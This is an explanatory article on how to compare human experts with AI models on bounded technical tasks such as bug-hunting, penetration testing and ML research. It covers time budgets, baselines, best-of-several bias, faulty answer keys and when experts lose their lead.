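# Comparing human experts with AI models on bounded technical tasks, and estimating how long the experts' lead will last

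## What it means for an expert to be ahead of a model

Researchers compare human experts with AI models by giving both the same technical task and scoring the results. The task may be to find security flaws in a program, build software, compete in a programming contest or run a machine learning experiment. AI companies make these comparisons partly to learn what their own models can do, and forecasters use the results to estimate how long people will stay better at the work. Both uses depend on what "ahead" means, and an expert can easily be ahead of a model in one sense of the word but not in another.

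Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told a conference that models were better vulnerability researchers than he was. He qualified this a few weeks later, in March 2026, on the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini*. He said he would beat the model if both spent the same amount of time reasoning about a self-contained piece of code about 300 lines long. (The spoken sentence is tangled, but the next one, "I'm still more intelligent than the model", leaves little doubt about what he meant.) But he could not read every C file in the Linux kernel, and a model could. An expert relies on intuition about where to look, which the model can do without because it looks everywhere. Carlini did not mind that half of the model's work would be wasted, for instance on drivers that the machine had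 not loaded.

This was a judgement, not an experimental result. Carlini was speaking off the cuff about his own employer's product. He gave 300 lines as an example of a small task, and there is no sign that he had looked for the length at which the advantage shifts between expert and model. One of the hosts doubted his claim even for short code, suggesting that both might reach the same result and the model might get there faster. Carlini agreed that models were "enormously fast". His remark also concerned one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which within weeks was no longer Anthropic's strongest. On April 7, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new model, described as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". In March, Carlini had said that Opus 4.6 succeeded in writing a working attack on the Firefox browser in one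 or two tries in 500. By October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) had details of five complete attack chains from an unreleased model, including one that takes over Chrome after a single click and one that takes over Linux machines with no click. The claim about 300 lines is best read as an account of how things stood in the spring of 2026.

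Its logic has held up better. On the same day, Carlini could be better than a model at reviewing a short file and worse than that model at finding bugs in Linux.

### Four meanings of "ahead"

In the 300-line contest, being ahead means getting *a better result in equal time*. The expert and the model each get an hour with the same code, and whichever finds more flaws, or more serious ones, is ahead.

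*A better result with unlimited time* means a better result once each side has worked until it has nothing to add. This is a separate way of being ahead, because a side that starts slowly may still finish higher. Reaching that point may take a person days or weeks, and for a model it usually means many fresh attempts, because one attempt can miss what another finds. In one of Carlini's projects, some starting points in the code yielded a bug in only two runs out of 20.

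Carlini's conference claim makes most sense as a claim about *more results per week*. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* records him telling the audience that he had never found a remotely exploitable overflow in the Linux kernel before, and that with language models he now had "a bunch". *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a more recent case. The maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, writes as pancake and had spent years searching the codebase of more than a million lines for flaws with the usual tools. In the autumn of 2026, a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model produced 372 vulnerability reports, which arrived in one email two weeks after the request. Pancake could reproduce every one and spotted no false positives. Perhaps pancake would still beat the model on some familiar 300 lines of radare2, but nobody could have produced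 that many reports in that time. One person then had to review and fix everything, so many more flaws were reported than repaired that week.

The remaining meaning is *a better result per dollar*. Experts charge by the hour, and model providers mostly charge by the token, a unit of text of about a word or less. Carlini's searches are little help in judging this because he does not pay for his tokens, as he pointed out on the podcast.

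The same expert and model can rank differently on each measure. In an invented example, an expert charges $90 an hour and a model costs $80 an hour to run. Both review small programs that each contain ten flaws. The expert works 40 hours a week, while the model runs as ten copies, day and night.

| Meaning of "ahead" | Expert | Model | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in one program in one hour | 3 | 2 | Expert |
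| Flaws found in one program with no time limit | 7 | 8 | Model |
| Flaws found per week, one hour per program | 120 | 3,360 | Model |
| Cost per flaw, one hour per program | $30 | $40 | Expert |

Neither the expert's skill nor the model's changes from row to row. The weekly figure follows from the hourly one (40 programs at three flaws each for the expert, against 1,680 programs at two each for the model), and so does the cost. If the provider halves its price, the model's cost per flaw falls to $20 and the model overtakes the expert in the last row without any gain in skill.

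### The parts of a comparison

A *bounded task* has a fixed statement, fixed materials and an agreed way to judge the result. Finding the flaws in one 300-line file, with a list of the known flaws for checking, is a bounded task, but keeping a company's software secure is not, because that work has no natural end. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the judging is good enough if two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict of pass or fail. A task can fail this test over a minor detail. For example, it may ask for a script without saying what to name the file, while the automatic checker looks for a particular file name, so a correct solution scores zero.

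The other terms are easier to see in a real study. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, set ten security professionals and several AI systems to break into the computer science network of a large research university, with the university's permission. (Penetration testing is the trade of attacking a client's systems in order to report the weaknesses.)

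The AI systems were *agents*, language models that can use tools and take many steps by themselves to finish a task. An agent in this study might scan the network, find an outdated server, look up its known weaknesses, try to exploit one and write a report. The *harness* makes this possible. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, files, instructions and repeated attempts. Lin and colleagues built a harness called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns jobs to any number of sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings before submission.

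An agent's score always reflects the model and the harness together, as Anthropic stresses. In the penetration test, OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran inside the ARTEMIS harness, two inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and none inside a third harness, CyAgent. Yet on Cybench, a set of short hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Because the harness mattered on a sprawling network but hardly at all on small puzzles, a statement such as "GPT-5 is behind the experts" is incomplete unless it specifies both the harness and the task.

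The *time budget* is how long a person or model is allowed to spend on a task. Organisers may also limit a model's tokens, money or computing time. The penetration test had a time budget of ten hours, so only the first ten of ARTEMIS's 16 hours counted. *Scope* is how much material each side has to examine. It was about 8,000 machines in the penetration test, and 300 lines or a whole kernel in Carlini's two examples.

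An *oracle* is a mechanical check of whether a result is right. The standard oracle in bug-hunting is a crash. A tester builds the program with a tool that halts it at any illegal use of memory, and if an input triggers the halt, the bug is real. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, accepted all 122 crashing inputs that Anthropic sent it after one such search. Many bugs have no such check. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that break their own implicit rules, for example by letting the wrong user in. These programs usually keep running, so people or other models have to judge each finding, and their mistakes become errors in the comparison.

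The *expert baseline* is the human performance, under stated conditions, that evaluators compare with a model's. In the university study, it is the scores of ten professionals, who each received $2,000, a student-level account and the same kind of virtual machine as the agents. Ten other people, or the same ten given two weeks, would have produced a different baseline.

Lin and colleagues scored each finding in the penetration test for technical difficulty and for severity, then added the two scores. The best professional came first with 111.4 points. The stronger version of ARTEMIS, which combined models from several companies, came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine professionals. A cheaper version that used only GPT-5 came seventh with 53.2. The best expert was therefore ahead in the sense of getting a better result in equal time, although that person had scouted the network from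 outside before the timed test began. If only severity is counted, the winner drops to fourth, another professional comes first and the stronger ARTEMIS stays second.

Ranking the contestants by points per dollar changes the order again. The cheap agent cost about $18 an hour and the strong one $59, while Lin and colleagues put a professional at about $60. Over ten hours, the cheap agent, which placed seventh, earned roughly 29 points per $100, compared with 19 for the first-placed professional and 16 for the strong agent. Using the $2,000 the professional actually received lowers the human figure to about 6. The agents also needed a researcher to watch them at all times, which presumably cost money that their figures leave out.

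These results show that the measures can disagree in real data, and at quite ordinary prices. They don't settle how penetration testers compare with agents in general, because ten people are too few for a statistical test, real engagements usually last one to two weeks, and the models date from 2025.

### Why "how long will experts stay ahead?" needs more words

Experts stay ahead until the date when a model's result first passes the expert baseline. That date depends on how the results are scored. In the invented table, the model has already passed the expert on two of the four rows, and the expert might stay ahead on the other two for a month or for years. Anyone estimating such a date first has to specify at least four things.

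A claim that an expert is ahead of a model must first specify the task, because skill at one kind of work carries over only partly to another. In March 2026 Carlini thought models were already very good at finding bugs, but he expected a human to be "much better, much faster" at turning a bug into a working attack, and he still trusted people more than models to write code. The same person often does these closely related jobs in the same week.

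Changing the time limit can make the experts' lead end earlier or later. The human testers at the university kept submitting findings throughout their ten hours, whereas Codex reported completion in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. A longer contest would have widened the experts' lead over those agents, and a 15-minute one might have erased it.

Any comparison of an expert with a model has to include the task's scope, because the effect of scope is hard to guess in advance. Carlini saw a small scope as favouring the expert and a large one as favouring the model, but in the penetration test, narrowing the search helped the model. ARTEMIS missed several weaknesses that the professionals had found among the 8,000 machines. When Lin and colleagues then gave it hints about where to look and what to look for, it found each of the four they tried at least once. The agent could carry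 out the attacks but had failed to notice the openings.

When people compare experts with models, they most often leave out the required reliability, which can matter as much as the other terms of the comparison. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 75% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row, as Anthropic calculates, is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. For a hypothetical expert who succeeds 90% of the time, these chances are 73% and 99.9%. The expert's lead is therefore less than two percentage points when one success is enough, as in a bug search with a good oracle, but about 31 points when every attempt has to succeed, as when a reviewer must catch the flaw in each of three risky changes to a program. These figures assume that attempts are independent. An expert or a model that misunderstands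 a problem may fail at it every time, and then repetition helps less than the formula predicts. Because the required reliability can change the comparison this much, the time horizon, a popular measure of progress that rates models by how long their tasks take people, is always stated with a success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

To be answerable, a question about how long experts will stay ahead must specify the experts, the task, the time limit, the agent's cost, and what counts as being ahead. For example, for how many more months will the median professional penetration tester, with ten hours and a network of 8,000 machines, score higher than the best agent costing no more than $60 an hour in at least four out of five contests? The answer may change if the time limit is two weeks instead of ten hours, or if the best of ten testers replaces the median one.

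## Choosing the experts, the tasks and the graders

The result of a comparison can depend on which expert is chosen. In the university penetration test, the stronger version of ARTEMIS beat the median professional and lost to the best one. A company that buys routine security reviews should care about the median, because it would otherwise hire a typical professional. Someone who wants to know whether people can still do anything that models cannot should look at the best expert or the best published result.

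*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes taking the human baseline from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, rather than from experts. This is reasonable for measuring general abilities, but not for specialist tasks such as finding flaws in a C file. Most adults would find none, so a model could easily beat them and still be much worse than a security researcher.

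### The best of two and the published record

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, set their baseline a little above the typical worker. They collected 100 office jobs, such as formatting an academic paper or calculating a payroll, which took people 2.32 hours on average. At least two junior workers did each job, and the better submission became the baseline. It averaged 27.79 points out of 100, against 17.91 for GLM-5.2, the best of five Chinese models. (The strongest American models did not take part.)

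The baseline's working time was calculated differently from its score, as the average of the two fastest acceptable attempts. When three people did a task, the score could come from a slow, careful worker whose hours were left out of that average. "Human" in these results therefore means a composite worker who is somewhat better than the average participant and sometimes faster.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used published results instead. They took five machine learning papers that had earned distinctions at 2025 conferences, removed each paper's new method from its code and left the older methods in place. An agent running GPT-5 then had 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent its own method. They divided its score by the paper's, so 1.0 means the agent matched the published result, which they call a "soft upper bound" on human performance.

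One run out of 15 beat the paper's result overall, but on only one of two measures. The task was to explain a model's predictions about time series. The agent scored 0.589 on the first measure, against the paper's 0.463, and 0.525 on the second, against 0.602. Dividing the agent's score by the paper's on each measure and averaging the two ratios gives 1.07. On the second measure, the agent also scored lower than an older method that came with the task, which scored 0.573.

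Scores relative to a record can also make an agent look better than it is. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, or 91% of the record, but a method in the starting code already reached 86.8%. A record should therefore be reported with a lower reference point, as Garikaparthi and colleagues do.

A record is also weak evidence of how experts and agents would compare if given equal time. The research in those five papers had no 12-hour limit, and Garikaparthi and colleagues picked the papers from 1,387 candidates that conferences had already singled out. Few of the researchers would produce another prizewinning method if they had only 12 hours to work on a new problem, so an agent that falls short of the record may still be ahead of them in a 12-hour contest.

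### Preparation, pay and familiarity

Experts need a chance to do well and a reason to try. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, paid 24 experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours each before starting. Zhou and colleagues interviewed their workers and tested them on sample jobs. They also offered bonuses of up to half a day's salary. An inspector had to accept the work first, and the bonus then depended mainly on finishing faster than others.

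That bonus may have encouraged the wrong thing. It rewarded speed once the work was good enough to pass, so workers had little reason to improve it further, but the comparison with the models was based on quality. Inspectors had accepted every human submission, sometimes after asking for revisions, yet on 29% of the jobs even the better submission scored zero in the final automatic marking. The inspectors may have been lenient, or the marking may have been harsh.

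Experts' familiarity with a task is harder to arrange than their pay. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe a black-hole calculation that one of them, Suvrat Raju, adapted from a paper he had co-written. It took about a day. They estimate that the few other experts able to do it without AI would have needed several days, because they would first have had to reconstruct the original calculation. The maintainer of a program has a similar advantage over an outside reviewer. Either could be the right person to test, depending on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. A company that might replace its outside auditors should test people who are new to the code, and one that might reassign its maintainers should test the maintainers.

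The material may also be in the model's training data. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web search, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 49 out of 50 to 46, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 stayed at 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature, so the models had evidently memorised much of it. An open-source program that a reviewer has never seen may likewise have appeared many times in the training data.

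Organisers also have to decide whether the experts may use AI. Zhou and colleagues forbade it. If they had allowed it, they would have measured people working with models, which is useful to know but a poor baseline for models working alone. But the ban also takes away a tool that more and more experts use every day.

The success rate also depends on whether organisers count people who give up. If ten reviewers start a task, six find the flaw and four abandon the attempt, the success rate is 60%, but it becomes 100% if the organisers count only those who finished. Garikaparthi and colleagues counted the model's failures. In a task about splitting scientific text into tokens, two of three runs produced no valid result, and the reported mean of 13.95 is exactly a third of the valid run's 41.85, as it would be if the failed runs scored zero. Zhou and colleagues sent unacceptable human work back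 for revision. They added the extra time to the worker's total, but the inspector's check could still have raised the human score.

A fair rule treats experts and models alike. Whatever they have produced when time runs out is their submission, and an empty submission scores zero. Either may try again after a power cut or a server crash, but only if the organisers wrote down that exception beforehand.

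### Which tasks to keep

Organisers can give either side a lead through their choice of tasks. If they discard every task that current models can do, experts will look better on the rest, even if the discarded tasks make up most of the job. Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for the hardest problems they could think of but kept the ones that agents could solve, because they wanted problems typical of research. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,715 proposals from office workers and dropped those that were too easy, unclear or impractical for a person under normal working conditions. The last filter ensures that the tasks suit people, but there was no equivalent check for models.

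The tasks also have to be new to both sides. Most of the physicists made theirs by changing the parameters of a calculation they had recently published, so that nobody could look up the answer or guess it from the old one. The same method should work for code, since changing how a recent program handles memory or permissions would make the old list of flaws out of date. But this only protects the answer, and an expert or a model that knows the original program still starts with an advantage.

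### What published baselines leave out

Readers can allow for an unusual baseline if they know where it came from, but reports often don't tell them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests in which models answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those omitted the number of participants. Just one stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the studies may have been careful, but readers can't check this from the reports.

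Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter by putting 960 of these questions to 100 people online under four sets of conditions. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. An earlier study had put human accuracy at 99% on one test that depends on tiny details in large images. The participants here, who could not zoom in, scored 61% at best.

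Time and tools also vary in code review, although the task is very different from looking at photographs and no one would limit a reviewer to 80 milliseconds. One reviewer might have an hour and a debugger, while another has a day but no way to run the program. If a report calls both "human performance", readers can't see this difference.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how many people took part in a human baseline, how they qualified and how the organisers recruited them. They also ask for the human scores with a measure of uncertainty, any differences between the human and AI tests, the time allowed, the time people spent, the resources available and the incentives. They point out that a poorly motivated human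 sample gives a low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison. McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to extend easily to cybersecurity, and none of these items is specific to biology.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, all written before the standard existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

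One of those six comparisons is uneven, as they note. On a virology test, the experts had to pick out every correct answer to a question, whereas Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models both scored 59% on the easier version, but 35% and 44% on the harder one. A study that takes its human score from earlier work therefore has to test the models in the same format.

### The advantage of extra attempts

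Keeping the best of several attempts raises a score even if skill is unchanged. Let X and Y be the scores of two independent attempts at one task, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The larger of the two equals (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2. The first term averages μ. The difference X − Y is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ√2, so its absolute value averages √(2/π) × σ√2 = 2σ/√π. The second term is half of this, so the better of two attempts averages σ/√π, or about 0.56 standard deviations, above the mean.

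The advantage keeps growing with more attempts, but more and more slowly. The table also shows the chance that the best of several attempts beats one attempt by an equally good opponent. For six attempts the chance is 6/7, because each of the seven scores is equally likely to be the highest, whatever the shape of the distribution.

| Attempts, keeping the best | Average gain, in standard deviations | Chance of beating one attempt by an equal |
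|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 86% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |

Suppose an expert and a model both average 60 points on a task, with a standard deviation of 10. A single attempt by the expert scores 60 on average, while the best of six attempts by the model averages 72.7. An evaluator who compared these scores would report a large lead for the model, even though the two perform equally well on average. Using the better score from two such experts would still leave the model seven points ahead.

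The bias can also favour people. Zhou and colleagues justified their best-of-two human baseline by arguing that human work varies a lot, while a model in a fixed harness gives more reproducible results. But the runs in *ResearchGym* suggest that a model's results can also vary a lot. With the same model, harness and tasks, the best of three runs averaged 0.76 of the published record, while all runs averaged 0.39.

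The best-of-two rule could account for the workers' entire lead of 9.88 points. The better of two scores always exceeds their average by half the difference between them, so a typical difference of about 20 points between two workers' scores on the same job would be enough. A difference that large is quite possible on a 100-point scale where many submissions score zero.

The best of several attempts is still a useful measure when the user can tell which attempts succeeded. In a bug search with an oracle, the user can run a model six times and keep whatever crashes the program. The user then gets everything the six runs found, at six times the price. Without an oracle, the user has to choose an answer without knowing which is best, so an evaluator who chooses with the answer key reports a score that no user could obtain. McCaslin and colleagues favour reporting both the mean and the maximum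 for dangerous abilities, since a single harmful answer may be enough to do damage.

Picking the best expert after the test has the same flaw. The winner among ten equally variable professionals scores 1.54 standard deviations above the average, partly through luck. If luck accounts for half of the variance in their scores, the winner will score only about 0.77 standard deviations above average on the next test. To measure the best expert, organisers should choose that person beforehand, from past results, and count only the new test.

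### Grading and faulty answer keys

An answer key can be wrong even when specialists write it, though most comparisons assume it is right. Chandra and colleagues used 50 problems that specialists had written and solved. The problems had numerical answers that would be hard to guess, and each response was checked against a key. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made mistakes on several problems, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the corrections, all of those answers from Astra were right, and the model had solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3.

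An expert baseline that treated the original solutions as correct would have given the experts 100% and penalized the model for correct answers wherever the experts were wrong. It would also have hidden the experts' mistakes, which are part of human performance. The comparison is still not a true contest, because the specialists had no common time limit and some of them used AI on their solutions. Each agent also made only one full pass through the problems, so scores could change by a point or two on another run.

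Answer keys like these are common enough to distort whole benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists trace each apparent mistake on six physics benchmarks to its source. On the three that draw on public exercises, the model was at fault in only four of 152 cases, and the rest came from defective questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading. In one case, an automatic grader gave zero to a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same value written as √6P/18.

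After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the second score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. For this benchmark and the three public ones, the physicists checked only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. This biases the corrected scores upward, because the check misses wrong answers that were marked right, as happens when the answer key and the model have the same error. The check on Astra's answers has the same limitation. A fairer audit would also include a random sample of the answers marked right, from both the model and the experts.

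Another safeguard is to grade the experts' reference work as if it were a submission. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on entire research projects, applied its scoring rules to the task authors' own papers and reports. Most got full marks, but one original paper scored 50%, and two references failed a requirement that would have blocked a submission. A low score need not mean that the rule is wrong, because a published paper may have had a slightly different aim from the task. But if the work of the expert who devised the task does not satisfy the rules, evaluators should review them before grading anyone else's work.

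Human graders should not know whose work they are reading. A grader who expects models to invent bugs may dismiss a strange but genuine finding, while a grader who is impressed by models may accept a vague one. Models often write in a recognisable style, so besides removing names, it helps to have someone copy each finding into a short form that gives the flaw's location, the input that triggers it and the harm it could do. Graders can also guess who wrote each submission after marking it. If their guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed and readers should know.

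### Testing one researcher against one model

Carlini's remark about 300 lines of code could be the basis for an experiment. Suppose a security researcher, chosen beforehand, and a particular model have the same amount of time to find as many flaws as they can. Both work on the same tasks, so that an unusually hard file affects both. Someone with no stake in the result prepares the files from private or newly written code that neither side has seen. Two other experts independently list the known flaws, and a few files contain none, so that false alarms lower the score.

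The tasks come in two scopes and three time budgets:

| Time budget | About 300 lines | About 30,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 tasks | 10 tasks |
| 1 hour | 47 tasks | 10 tasks |
| 4 hours | 10 tasks | 10 tasks |

Each task appears in only one cell, because the researcher would remember code she had already reviewed. The 97 tasks take her up to 142 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. Forty-seven tasks in every cell would take more than 12 weeks, so it is better to name one main contest in advance, here an hour with 300 lines, and treat the other cells as a search for large effects. A random order keeps practice and fatigue from favouring one cell. She uses her normal tools, apart from AI, and earns a bonus for valid findings.

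The model makes five fresh attempts at each task within the same time budget. The researcher wins a task if she scores higher than the median of the five. This is fair to both sides because, if all six attempts came from the same distribution, she would beat the median half the time but the best of the five only one time in six.

Two graders mark the six anonymous submissions for each task. When a submission contains a flaw missing from the list, they try to reproduce it. If the flaw is real, they add it to the list and mark all six again. A third grader settles disagreements. A written plan should include all these rules and define what counts as a tie, and a few practice tasks will show whether the plan works. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) likewise recommends a pilot and an analysis plan before the evaluation.

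The simplest way to analyse the result is the sign test, which ignores ties and calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. The chance of nine or more heads in ten tosses is 11/1,024, and doubling it, because either side might have won, gives 2.1%. Eight wins in ten would give 10.9%, so at the usual 5% threshold the researcher needs at least nine wins in ten decided tasks. In 20 decided tasks she needs at least 15, since 15 wins give 4.1% and 14 give 11.5%.

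Ten tasks are enough only if one side is far better. If the researcher would really win 70% of such tasks in the long run, she has just a 15% chance of winning nine or more out of ten, and a 42% chance of winning 15 or more out of 20. The number of decided tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting her lead is roughly

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.2]² ≈ 47.

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold, 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, and 0.2 is the difference between a 70% win rate and a 50% one. If a fifth of the tasks are likely to end in ties, she should prepare 59. Extra runs of the model make each comparison less noisy, but they do not reduce the number of tasks she needs, because five runs on each of 47 tasks still count as 47 tasks.

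The ten-task cells need more caution. With five of them, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will cross the threshold by luck, even if the two sides are equally good in all five. The sign test also ignores margins, so a researcher who wins nine tasks by one minor flaw each and misses a catastrophic flaw in the tenth still passes. The average difference in score should appear next to the number of wins.

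Even if one security researcher beat the model on all 47 tasks, it would not be certain that researchers in general would beat it. More tasks give a more precise estimate of her win rate, but they don't show how much other researchers differ from her. In the penetration test, the cheaper version of ARTEMIS beat half of the professionals, so if Lin and colleagues had tested only one, the result would have depended on whom they picked. To learn about the profession, organisers have to repeat the experiment with many researchers and select them by a better method than taking volunteers. The sign test then applies to researchers instead of tasks. In a sample of ten, at least nine would have to beat the model before organisers could conclude, at the 5% threshold, that most of the profession does.

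## Giving both sides the same time

A model may beat a security researcher after 15 minutes with a file and lose to her after four hours. Models tend to score early, while experts tend to spend the first hour or two working out what the problem is, and their scores climb later. An evaluator who sets only one time limit will miss this change, and the choice of limit can determine which side wins. It is better to score both sides at several points and plot the scores against time.

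### RE-Bench and the slow human start

The best-known curves of this kind come from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks released in late 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for abilities that could lead to catastrophe. One task is to speed up a piece of low-level code for a graphics processor (GPU), and another is to build a language model without using division or exponentiation. A third is to repair a model's table of word representations, which the organisers have shuffled.

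Neev Parikh of METR explained the design in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview recorded that December for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Every task comes with a working but poor solution, which scores 0. The task's author spends several days on a better one, which scores 1, and a contestant who achieves half of that improvement gets about 0.5. Contestants can check their score at any time. The experts came from METR's professional contacts, leading graduate programmes and METR's job applicants. METR usually gave each expert one task, suited to their experience, and allowed eight hours for each task. The experts worked with the same GPUs as the agents and could use the internet and chatbots, so the human baseline already included some help from AI.

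According to Parikh, the experts made little progress in the first two hours because they were reading and getting their bearings. The agents would write a solution in the first three minutes and make some progress within 15. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, an annual survey of the field, reports that the best AI systems score four times as high as the experts with a two-hour budget, while the experts score twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours. At eight hours, the agents ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts, so the experts overtook them somewhere between two and eight hours. The fourfold ratio exaggerates the early gap, since the experts had hardly begun to score.

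However, no expert worked for 32 hours. METR drew four experts' eight-hour results at random, kept the best, and averaged over many such draws. It extended the agents' curves in the same way but with shorter runs, so an eight-hour budget could mean the best of 16 half-hour attempts. The right-hand end of the human curve therefore shows that the best of four experts beats a typical one, which would be true even if they were all equally skilled. It does not measure what one expert would achieve with three more days.

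The agents of 2024 did much better with sixteen short attempts than with one long one, because they tended to get stuck repeating an approach that had failed. Restarting only works if there is a score for picking the best attempt and the task can start again from a clean copy. Neither condition holds for an agent that has one chance to repair a live database.

RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates from METR's later run logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), one of the strongest agents in the original study, passed 9% of the time. GPT-5 passed 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. Pass rates measure something different from the 2024 scores, so they can't be added to the old curves. But experts can have little room to overtake a model that passes nearly every time, unless the pass mark is low. Wider evidence also suggests that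 the point at which experts overtake agents has moved. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress is easy to verify. They do much worse on work that needs strategic judgement.

### What moves the crossing point

A simple formula helps to explain how a crossing can move, or vanish. Suppose an expert needs *d* hours to understand a task. Her score then rises towards a final value *E*, fast at first and more slowly later, so that after *t* hours it is

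E × (1 − e^(−(t − d)/τ)).

Here τ is the time in which she covers about 63% of the distance to her final score. Suppose also that the model reaches its own final score, *M*, so early that its climb can be ignored. The expert draws level when the two scores are equal, which happens at

t* = d + τ × ln(E / (E − M)).

The table uses invented values: one hour of reading, τ of three hours and a final expert score of 90.

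| Model's final score | Time at which the expert draws level |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2.2 hours |
| 45 | 3.1 hours |
| 60 | 4.3 hours |
| 75 | 6.4 hours |
| 90 | Never |

Each row adds 15 points to the model's score, and each time the crossing moves later by a slightly larger amount, until it disappears. After the crossing has moved from 2.2 to 3.1 to 4.3 hours, two more improvements of the same size would end the experts' lead on day-long tasks, though a forecaster who had seen only those three values might expect the lead to last for many model generations.

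The crossing stays at 4.3 hours even if the model reaches 60 points in one minute instead of ten. But if the expert reads faster and understands the task half an hour sooner, she draws level half an hour sooner.

Real curves are less smooth. A score may jump when someone finds a trick, and a model in a good harness can keep improving for hours. Both happened in a test that Anthropic uses to hire engineers.

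### Anthropic's hiring test

Tristan Hume is a lead on Anthropic's performance optimisation team, whose engineers make AI models run efficiently on specialised chips. In late 2023 the team had more promising applicants than it could interview, so Hume spent two weeks designing a take-home test. About 1,000 candidates completed it over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. Hume describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how Claude models beat one version of the test after another.

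Candidates optimise a program to run in as few clock cycles as possible on an imaginary chip, simulated in Python. The chip resembles Google's TPUs. It has several units that can work during the same cycle, instructions that process many numbers at once, and a small, fast memory that the programmer has to manage by hand. The program traverses a tree, a common task in computing, and at first it does everything one step at a time. Candidates rearrange it to use more of the chip at once. In the original version, they first had to find a bug. They could use AI tools throughout, as they would on the job.

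The test originally had a four-hour limit. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Then an early version of Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test from there. It added new machine features and dropped the task of spreading the program over several processor cores, which Opus 4 had already solved. Hume also cut the limit to two hours, because four-hour tests were hard to schedule.

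The shorter limit probably hurt people more than models. Hume noticed that candidates typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. If the reading takes an hour under either limit, a candidate has three hours left to optimise under the old one and only one under the new. Halving the limit then removes two-thirds of the productive time. (The second version had cleaner starting code, which may have saved some reading.)

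Claude Opus 4.5 was the next to catch up. An early copy reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory speed ruled out anything better. After Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found the trick and matched the best human two-hour result in the same time.

This was a generous hint, because it revealed that the apparent limit was not a real one. The human result had advantages of its own, though. It was the best from a large pool of candidates, and the person behind it had made heavy use of Claude 4. Anthropic then ran Opus 4.5 in an internal harness built for long runs, where it beat the human result within two hours. Hume published these cycle counts:

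| Clock cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about equal to the best human result in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours of computing |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
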